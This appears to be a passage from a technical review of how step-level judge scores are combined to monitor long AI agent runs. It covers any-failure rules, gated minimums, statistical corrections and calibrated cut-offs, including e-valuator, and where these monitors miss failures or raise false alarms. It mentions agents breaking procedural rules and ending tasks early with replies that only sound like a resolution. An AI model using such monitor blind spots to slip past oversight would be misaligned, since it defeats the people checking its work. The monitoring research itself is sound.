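Studies of language-model judges provide less direct evidence. None of those discussed below compares the minimum, the mean and other rules on the same set of step judgments, so they show how particular rules behave but not which rule is best.

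### Failing a run for any mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six language models read whole runs and name the first mistake, if there was one. A run fails if the judge names any step, which is an any-failure rule. The table shows error rates for two of the judges, calculated from the published precision and recall. The software runs average 28 steps, and the terminal runs, in which agents type commands to a computer, average 33.

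| Task | Judge | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | GPT-5.5 | 18% | 55% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 17% |
| Terminal | GPT-5.5 | 2% | 79% |
| Terminal | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 51% |

Some of these verdicts are poor despite their high F1 scores. The best F1 on terminal runs was 88.2%, but a rule that marked every run as failed would have scored 85.7%, because 541 of the 721 runs contained a mistake.

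These rates use the step standard, with a narrow definition of a mistake. Rahman and colleagues count a step as wrong only if it is a decision that changes something, is wrong given what the agent knew, and leads away from any path to a solution. Agents often learn by trying things, so a failed command can be harmless, and a judge that flagged every error message would raise many false alarms under this definition.

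Agents also repair some of their mistakes. In the larger collection of runs from which the benchmark comes, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs with a mistake. The figure was 72% for software tasks, where the agent can see its errors from failing tests, and 19% for terminal tasks. If a perfect step judge failed every run with a mistake, 72% of the software runs it rejected would therefore be false fails under the result standard.

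The rule would also produce false passes under that standard. In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually with no single turning point, so a judge looking for a first mistake would find none.

The last-step rule would do worse with correctness scores. In 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs, the final step was correct on its own, so the rule would pass these runs even with a perfect step judge.

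Mistakes tend to come in bursts. In terminal runs, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. If the chance of a mistake depends only on the previous step, a burst lasts 1/(1 − 0.581), or about 2.4 steps, on average. Two or three low scores barely move the mean score of a 33-step run, but they largely determine the mean of its three lowest scores.

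Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters that labels every step. For best-of-N selection, they ranked runs by Scout's probability that each run was correct, which avoids the ties that pass-or-fail verdicts produce. This raised success on 89 terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%.

### Failing a run for any flagged segment

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) applied an any-failure rule to much longer records. Language models played government institutions under three systems of authority, and a judge looked for corruption in 28,112 transcript segments. A run failed if the judge flagged any segment as corrupt with a confidence of at least 70 out of 100 and a score of at least 3 out of 5.

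They report the share of failed runs instead of flagged segments because the segment rate depends on where they cut the transcript. The run verdict also shows what they want to know, which is whether an episode contained any corruption. They acknowledge that this verdict still depends on length. Their main results cover 180 runs, with an average of about 156 segments per run if all the segments came from these runs.

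On 200 human-labelled segments, the judge's corruption flag had a precision of 82% and a recall of 74%. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru infer that their reported rates are slightly too low. That inference holds for segments but not for runs, because a single false alarm is enough to fail a clean run. If 10% of the sampled segments were corrupt, this precision and recall would mean the judge flagged 1.8% of the clean ones. At that rate, 94% of clean 156-segment runs would fail if false alarms were independent.

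In one setting, 9 of 10 runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet had no qualifying segment, so the real false-alarm rate there must have been much lower. The confidence and score cut-offs probably removed some false alarms.

The any-segment rule also can't distinguish between conditions when every run fails. Qwen3.5-4B failed all 30 of its runs, so the verdicts can't show whether the system of authority affected its conduct. The share of flagged segments might have shown a difference.

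A test of phone agents shows the same trade-off when the rule combines two detectors. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation*, evaluated OS-Sentinel, a safety checker that flags a run if either its keyword rules or a vision-language model (one that reads images and text) does. The published rates imply these counts for 102 unsafe and 102 safe runs:

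| Detector | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 58 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25 | 12 |
| Either one | 69 | 48 |

If the two detectors had erred independently, together they would have flagged about 69 unsafe runs and 49 safe ones. The actual counts were close to these, which suggests that very different detectors can have nearly independent errors, unlike repeated checks by similar models. Combining them still adds false alarms as well as detections.

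### Giving some failures more weight

The steps of an agent run differ in importance more than the lines of a proof do. A wrong payment matters more than an awkward greeting, but an ordinary minimum treats equal scores alike. AgentPex, the system that Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, built to check agents against their instructions, uses a compromise called the gated minimum:

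final score = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores)

Each score runs from 0 to 100 and rates one aspect of the whole run, not a single step. Critical aspects have a weight of 3, important ones 2 and minor ones 1. Following the expected plan and obeying rules about what the agent says are always critical, while doing things in the required order is important. Reaching the right final state is minor but becomes critical if AgentPex detects that the outcome is wrong.

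In one example, a customer with seven flight reservations asks an agent to find the conflicts and then cancel two bookings. The agent cancels the right two, so the benchmark gives it full marks. AgentPex finds four minor style violations and gives 85 for the rules on what the agent says. It also finds that the agent sent messages alongside tool calls, which the rules forbid, and did not check that the cancellations had succeeded. The final score is the lowest of the critical scores, which is 85.

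A more serious failure can lower the score by less. Suppose a run scores 0 for the order of its actions and 100 for its plan, its messages, its tool inputs and its final state. With weights of 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1, the average is 900/11, or 82. No critical score is lower, so the run gets 82, almost the same as the run with the style lapses. Sharma and colleagues give verifying a customer's identity before changing an account as an example of an ordering rule. If the agent skips this check and the failure doesn't also lower a critical score, the gate has no effect.

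Overlapping rules can make the score too low. Sharma and colleagues note that two evaluators may penalize the same action, which lowers the average twice. If one of the evaluators is critical, the overlap can also cause an ordinary lapse to cap the whole score.

Applying an any-failure rule to every instruction would often be too strict. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that earned full marks for their outcome, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. The most common violation in the study was sending a message and a tool call together, which often does no harm.

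A gate could also apply to critical steps, such as payments and deletions. Suppose 3 of a run's 50 steps are critical and the judge independently flags 2% of good steps. A minimum over the critical steps would fail 6% of good runs, compared with 64% for a minimum over all 50. But the gated rule would catch errors in the other steps only if they lowered the average enough to fail the run.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* judges process and outcome separately. The process score is points earned divided by points available, which is a weighted mean over the task's requirements. The outcome verdict is a yes or no. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall can therefore earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

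The points system is designed so that an early error does not also lower the agent's score on later requirements. A separate check looks for unrequested actions, such as buying a warranty, because a list of requirements written in advance can't cover them all. Such an action usually makes the agent fail on outcome but takes only some points off the process score, depending on how serious it is.

### Failures by omission

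Sometimes an agent fails because it stops too soon. In one of Naagarajan and Streif's examples, an agent looks up an airline customer's details and then transfers the case to a human without making the requested change. No tool returns an error, and the conversation ends politely.

Of 596 failed customer-service runs that were replayed, only 66 had a point after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required result. In the other 89%, the task was still achievable when the agent stopped. But on a newer benchmark, 87% of GPT-4.1's failed telecom runs did have such a point.

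A judge given the whole run can still miss an omission. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 early stops planted in correct runs, but only 6 of 13 that occurred when a language model acted as the agent. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then gave a reply that sounded like a resolution. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that passed the automatic checks, while the step-checking judge flagged 4.

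Judging in chunks makes omissions harder to detect, because every chunk may contain only sensible steps. The minimum, mean and product will then all be high. The judge needs to check the task's requirements as well as the agent's steps.

Yang and colleagues' method, CRATE, judges a run in two stages. A vision-language model first describes what each screenshot shows and what the agent's action does. It then reads all the descriptions and the final screenshot, lists the task's conditions, and fails the run if any condition lacks clear evidence. One task required the agent to open two articles. CRATE detected that the agent had opened only one, while a competing method passed the run.

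CRATE leaves the final decision to a language model, but a formula can express the same idea. Let eᵢⱼ be the strength of the evidence at step i that the agent has met requirement j. Then

trajectory score = min over requirements j of (max over steps i of eᵢⱼ)

This rule scores each requirement by the step that best supports it, then takes the lowest of those scores. In the example, every step could score 0.95 as an action, so the ordinary minimum would be 0.95. But if the strongest evidence of a second article in any step scores only 0.05, this rule gives 0.05.

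This rule produces more false passes on longer runs. Suppose an agent misses one requirement, and each step has an independent 1% chance of looking like evidence that the agent met it. If the other requirements have clear support, the rule wrongly accepts 9.6% of 10-step runs and 39.5% of 50-step runs. False fails depend mainly on the number of requirements, because each requirement needs only one clear piece of evidence.

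Yang and colleagues also tested CRATE without its step descriptions, on 38 failed and 24 successful phone runs. The published rates imply these counts:

| What the final judge receives | Qwen2.5-VL: false passes | Qwen2.5-VL: false fails | GPT-4o: false passes | GPT-4o: false fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step descriptions and final screenshot | 8 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| All screenshots and actions at once | 26 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
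| Final screenshot only | 2 | 9 | 1 | 13 |

Describing the steps separately helped Qwen2.5-VL a lot but changed GPT-4o's result by only one run. Judging from the final screenshot alone produced almost as few errors in total, though most were false fails because the screenshot often didn't show evidence of earlier work.

### Agreement with people

The best verifiers agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but people agree less on process than on outcome. At least two annotators judged each of 106 web runs for *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. The table gives agreement as Cohen's κ.

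| Judgment | Between people | Between verifier and people |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Process | 0.36 to 0.45 | 0.43 |

For this comparison, a run passed on process if it earned at least 80% of its points. Measured against the annotators' labels, the verifier had 8% false passes and 31% false fails on outcome, and 20% false passes and 29% false fails on process. A verifier can therefore show similar agreement with people and still often reject good runs.

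Annotators can agree more about an agent's process when the question is narrower. Using a strict definition of a mistake, Rahman and colleagues' annotators reached a κ of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one.

Human annotators can also miss errors. After the annotators of the web runs saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly all from success to failure. The researchers attribute the changes to failures the annotators had overlooked, though some annotators may have deferred to the verifier.

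## How can the false-fail rate be held fixed at any length?

There are two main ways to keep the false-fail rate within a limit, such as 5%, as trajectories get longer. A user can make each piece harder to fail as the number of pieces grows, or set one cut-off from the scores of whole trajectories already confirmed as good. The second method usually keeps the actual rate closer to the limit. But it guarantees only an average rate, so long good trajectories can still fail far more often than short ones.

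### Correcting for the number of pieces

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-fail rate α equally among the n pieces, so the judge may flag each good piece with probability at most α/n. The Šidák correction solves the any-failure formula for the per-piece rate, which gives a limit of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n). The table uses α = 5%.

| Pieces | Bonferroni rate per piece | Šidák rate per piece |
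|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.500% | 0.512% |
| 100 | 0.0500% | 0.0513% |

Stricter cut-offs for failing a piece let more errors through. In the earlier normal model, a bad piece that scores three standard deviations below good ones passes 9% of the time when judged alone and 61% of the time as one of 100.

Bonferroni keeps the false-fail rate at or below the target however the false alarms are related, because the chance of at least one can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Šidák hits the target exactly if false alarms are independent, and stays at or below it if passing some good pieces never makes the others less likely to pass. Bonferroni is usually the better choice because it assumes less and the two corrections are nearly the same.

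Both corrections require a cut-off at which the judge flags very few good pieces, and a judge that gives only round scores may not have one. The number of pieces must also be known in advance. A monitor running while the agent works can instead allow step t a false-fail rate of α/(t(t + 1)). These rates never add up to more than α, but they shrink quickly. With α = 5%, step 1 gets 2.5%, step 10 gets 0.045% and step 100 gets 0.0005%.

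*GridAnchor* (2026), a system for checking messages between AI agents that run an energy network, uses a correction that can also flag several moderately suspicious claims together. With 100 claims and a 5% limit, it flags any claim with a p-value of at most 0.05%, as Bonferroni does, but it also flags two claims if both p-values are at most 0.1%, or ten if all are at most 0.5%. If every claim is clean and the p-values are independent, the chance of any flag is still at most 5%. But *GridAnchor* applies this limit separately at each time step, so it doesn't cover a whole run.

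Bonferroni is much stricter than necessary when false alarms overlap. Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, monitored an image generator over 18 steps for signs that it was reproducing a training image. With the false-alarm rate capped at 5%, Bonferroni cut-offs flagged only 1.7% to 2.1% of innocent trajectories, because scores at neighbouring steps were strongly related. A cut-off calibrated on whole trajectories flagged 4.4% to 5.0%. Both methods caught more than 99% of the reproductions, so the test was too easy to show how many more errors Bonferroni's strictness would miss. Bonferroni also needed at least 359 innocent trajectories for calibration, compared with 19 for the other method. Its minimum rises with the number of steps and would be 1,999 for 100 steps.

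### A second look at flagged pieces

Checking each flag again before counting it also reduces false fails, as an earlier example showed. If the two looks are independent and equally accurate, with false-alarm rate a and miss rate b, then

combined false-alarm rate = a²

combined miss rate = 1 − (1 − b)²

For example, a false-alarm rate of 2% per piece falls to 0.04%, while a miss rate of 30% per piece rises to 51%. Over 100 pieces, the false-fail rate drops from 87% to 3.9%.

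Under the normal model, a single look with a cut-off set to give the same 0.04% false-fail rate would miss 78% of bad pieces. The second look does better because it adds information. Averaging two independent scores for every piece would miss only 38% at that rate, but the judge would have to examine every piece twice instead of only the flagged ones.

These gains depend on the second look making its errors independently of the first. If the second look repeats half of the false alarms, the false-alarm rate per piece falls only to 1%, and 63% of good 100-piece trajectories still fail. Ye and colleagues sampled ten critiques of each mathematical step from the same model. Disagreement among the critiques predicted whether the model's verdict was right with an AUROC of 0.68, so repeated looks exposed some of the model's mistakes but missed many.

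A second check can also make the verdict stricter. When *AgentV-RL* (2026) uses its verifier to decide whether a solution needs revision, the solution is accepted only if it passes both a forward and a backward check. If the checks are independent, this squares the false-pass rate but nearly doubles a small false-fail rate.

### Calibrating on whole trajectories

Calibrating on whole trajectories avoids modeling how the steps are related. The user collects n good trajectories, records the lowest step score in each, and sorts these scores. A new trajectory fails if its lowest score is below the k-th lowest on the list.

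If the new trajectory is good and comes from the same source as the others, its lowest score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 lowest scores. Setting the cut-off at the kth lowest score on the list therefore keeps the false-fail rate to at most k/(n + 1). For a 5% limit, the cut-off is the lowest score on the list with 19 good trajectories and the fifth lowest with 99.

This argument requires the trajectories to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but the steps within a trajectory don't have to be, as *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out for robot monitoring. The method also works for the mean, the product or any other rule, if the user records that rule's score for each good trajectory. Rules calibrated this way have the same limit on false fails, so users can compare them by how many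 bad trajectories each one passes.

The limit of k/(n + 1) holds on average over the calibration sets the user might have drawn. With only 19 trajectories, the cut-off's actual false-fail rate has a 14% chance of being above 10%.

### E-valuator's threshold algorithm

Sadhuka and colleagues protect against an unlucky calibration set by allowing the false-fail rate to exceed α only with a small probability δ. Their method, e-valuator, sets the cut-off as follows:

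1. Choose α and δ, and count the successful trajectories, n, in the calibration set.
2. If (1 − α)^n is greater than δ, there are too few. Set the cut-off to infinity, so that the monitor never rejects anything.
3. Give each step a suspicion score based on the work so far, such as 1 minus the judge's score. Record the highest suspicion in each successful trajectory.
4. Sort these n maxima from lowest to highest.
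5. Find the smallest k for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability 1 − α is at least k with probability δ or less.
6. Use the k-th maximum as the cut-off. Reject a new trajectory as soon as its suspicion exceeds it.

The ideal cut-off is the level that a share α of successful trajectories exceed. The chosen cut-off is too low only if at least k of the n maxima fell below that level, and step 5 keeps the probability of this at or below δ. The overall false-fail rate is therefore at most α + δ.

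Sadhuka and colleagues give nine-tenths of the budget to α and one-tenth to δ, so a 5% budget becomes 4.5% and 0.5%. The data requirement is

n ≥ log 0.005 / log 0.955 = 115.07

The user therefore needs at least 116 successful trajectories. With exactly 116, the cut-off is the highest suspicion among them, and the false-fail rate averages 1/117, or about 0.9%. With 1,000 trajectories it averages about 3%, so more data lets the rule use more of its false-fail budget and catch more errors. A 1% budget requires at least 765 successful trajectories.

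These figures cover only the data for setting the cut-off. The experiments also used half of the calibration data to fit the density ratio described below. With that split, an agent that succeeds half the time would need about 464 labelled runs for a 5% budget.

Small studies can easily have too few good runs to set a cut-off. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, had 23 independent groups of good runs for calibrating a monitor of web agents. Keeping the false-alarm rate to at most 5% with 95% confidence required 59 groups, and keeping it to at most 10% required 29. The monitor therefore had no usable cut-off and raised no alarms, which Gao doesn't count as successful control of false alarms.

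The same approach can limit false passes if the user calibrates on bad trajectories. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) did this for mathematical solutions and kept false passes within the chosen limit, but strict limits produced many false fails. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests whether cut-offs for robot monitors keep both error rates within set limits. If the judge is weak, there may be no cut-off that meets both limits.

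### A density ratio learned from the scores

The threshold algorithm limits false fails for any suspicion score, but the number of failures it catches depends on which score it uses. E-valuator's second part learns a suspicion score from the whole sequence of judge scores. After step t, it estimates the likelihood ratio

Mₜ = p(s₁, …, sₜ if the run fails) / p(s₁, …, sₜ if the run succeeds)

For each t, a logistic regression predicts the chance of success, g, from the scores so far. If r is the share of all runs that succeed, then

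Mₜ = (1 − g)/g × r/(1 − r)

Suppose 60% of runs succeed, but the scores so far reduce the chance of success to 20%. Then Mₜ is 4 × 1.5 = 6, so a failing run is six times as likely as a successful one to produce these scores.

With the true densities, Mₜ would be a test martingale, a quantity that starts at 1, is never negative and, for a successful run, has an expected next value equal to its current value. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who bets at fair odds that the run will fail.

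By Ville's inequality, the chance that Mₜ ever reaches 1/α in a successful run is at most α. To keep the false-fail rate at or below 5%, the cut-off is 20. If more than 5% of successful runs reached 20, a gambler who started with 1 and always stopped at 20 would end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets. The limit holds however many steps the monitor checks, and the cut-off needs no calibration data.

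In practice, e-valuator only estimates the ratio, so a cut-off based on Ville's inequality can fail. A randomized version of that cut-off exceeded its budget on four of Sadhuka and colleagues' six datasets. Schirmer and colleagues found that the plain 1/α cut-off exceeded budgets of 5% and 10% on solutions by Mistral-7B. E-valuator therefore uses the estimated ratio as a suspicion score and sets its cut-off with the threshold algorithm.

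### How well the density ratio works

Three of the six datasets contain mathematics problems, and the other three contain other kinds of questions. Sadhuka and colleagues used three agents: two that call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. They calibrated on 20% of each dataset and tested on the rest, over 50 random splits. The table shows results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a budget of 40% false fails.

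| Method | Failures caught | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, rejecting below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Calibrated worst score | 36% | 12% |
| Density ratio, calibrated | 78% | 31% |

The table exaggerates the density ratio's advantage, because the calibrated worst score used only 12 of its 40 points. The first two rows apply the min rule to the same scores at different cut-offs. With a random choice between those cut-offs, the min rule could have a false-fail rate of 31% and would then catch about 55% of failures. The density ratio would still be up to 23 points ahead.

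Schirmer and colleagues found less benefit from e-valuator. On mathematical solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, a calibrated cut-off on the raw scores caught failures about as well and flagged them earlier. The measured delay covers only the failures that each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late can look slower.

The quality of the judge may explain the different results, because a learned rule may have more to correct when the raw scores are poor. Schirmer and colleagues used a Qwen PRM for mathematics, whereas Sadhuka and colleagues used an older PRM on a comparable dataset. Schirmer and colleagues' tests on harmful text fit this explanation. The simple cut-off caught the most failures when the judge had been trained for the task, but e-valuator caught the most when the judge was a general safety model.

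### Why calibrated step scores are not enough

If a step score is calibrated, 80% of the runs that receive 0.8 succeed. Calibration doesn't control the false-fail rate, because that rate depends on how often successful runs get a low score.

Sadhuka and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose that out of 100,000 runs, 99,000 score 0.005 and 1,000 score 0.5. If the scores are calibrated, 495 runs in the first group and 500 in the second are successful. Rejecting every run that scores below 0.01 then fails 495 of the 995 successful runs, or about half. This happens because successful runs are rare overall and the low-scoring group is 99 times as large as the other.

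A long trajectory makes this worse because it has more chances of a low score. Sadhuka and colleagues recalibrated their judges' scores and rejected a run if any score fell below the budget, but the false-fail rates still exceeded the budget.

### Where the guarantee stops

Calibration on whole trajectories controls the false-fail rate averaged over all good trajectories, so the rate can still vary with length. Suppose 90% of the good trajectories have 10 steps and 10% have 100, and false alarms occur independently at the same rate on every step. A cut-off that fails 5% of all good trajectories then fails 2.8% of the short ones and 25% of the long ones. Collecting more calibration data doesn't remove this difference.

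The guarantee no longer applies if the deployed trajectories are longer than those in the calibration set. With the same cut-off, 25% of good 100-step trajectories would fail, and 76% of good 500-step trajectories would. E-valuator also can't fit a ratio for steps beyond those in its data, so it reuses the last one it fitted.

Even an exact test martingale wouldn't guarantee the same false-fail rate at every length. Ville's inequality limits the rate no matter how long the monitor keeps checking, but the limit applies to the average over all successful runs, so the longest runs could account for most of the false fails.

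A change in tasks can also break the guarantee. Gao calibrated monitors of a tool-using agent on some tasks and tested them on others, counting a set of ten attempts as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt in it. Cut-offs meant to allow a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or more would have had a 0.17% chance of occurring. Rates also differed between groups of tasks. With the limit set at 5%, one monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack.

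### Separate cut-offs for short and long trajectories

The direct remedy is to divide good trajectories into length bands and calibrate each band separately. *GridAnchor* calibrates by claim type instead of length, using six types, and its limit on false alarms applies within each type.

The next table again uses the mix of 10-step and 100-step trajectories. Each bad trajectory contains one bad step, which scores on average three standard deviations below a good step.

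| Cut-off | Good 10-step failed | Good 100-step failed | Bad 10-step caught | Bad 100-step caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all lengths | 2.8% | 25% | 60% | 69% |
| One for each length | 5% | 5% | 68% | 42% |

Separate cut-offs for each length fail fewer long good trajectories but also pass more long bad ones. Equal false-fail rates may therefore be the wrong goal if errors in long trajectories are especially harmful.

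Each band also needs its own data. With e-valuator's algorithm and a 5% budget, three bands would require at least 348 successful trajectories. Repeated runs of the same task may not count as separate evidence. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which calibrates separate groups of tool-call arguments, warns that related items from one episode can make the sample seem larger than it is. Bands could also encourage padding, because a longer trajectory gets a more lenient cut-off on each step.

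A run's length isn't known in advance during live monitoring, but the cut-off can vary by step. For robots, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) averages the scores of successful runs at each step, then uses other successful runs to set how far above that average a score may rise. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) keeps a constant cut-off, describing varying ones as unsuitable for episodes of different lengths. Its real-robot calibration used only 20 successful runs, and it notes that a single outlier could raise the cut-off enough for the monitor to miss many failures.

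### Learned combining rules

Some learned rules use more than a list of step scores. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) argues that the last step's confidence or a simple average loses too much information. Its method measures how an agent's confidence changes across the run and how stable it is within each step. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a version in which a logistic regression turns 48 such features into a probability of success.

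In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network to predict failure from agents' actions and the results they received. The network updates a summary of the run after each step. They used only the final outcomes as labels and set the alarm cut-off from the highest predicted risk in each successful calibration run. The table gives results for two of their four benchmarks with a 10% budget, averaged over models that predict failure within different numbers of steps.

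| Benchmark | Failures caught before the last step | False alarms before the last step |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web tasks) | 56% | 7.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 93% | 11.7% |

On τ²-Bench, the false-alarm rate was above 10% in all 18 combinations of model and random seed. The models share the same data split, so these are not 18 independent violations. The guarantee also allows some splits to exceed the budget.

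A simpler network that received only the average of the step features ranked risky moments at least as well as one that learned from the order of the steps in 15 of 24 settings. Learned rules can also use length as a sign of failure. If long runs often fail in the training data, such a rule may assign high risk to long runs that are going well, and a single calibrated cut-off would not correct this.

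As in best-of-N selection, a better judge can matter more than a better combining rule. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested reward models on translations of problems into formal logic. When fixed rules combined a PRM's step scores, AUROC ranged from 0.756 with the min rule to 0.803 with the best rule. A generative reward model that judged the whole translation reached 0.956.
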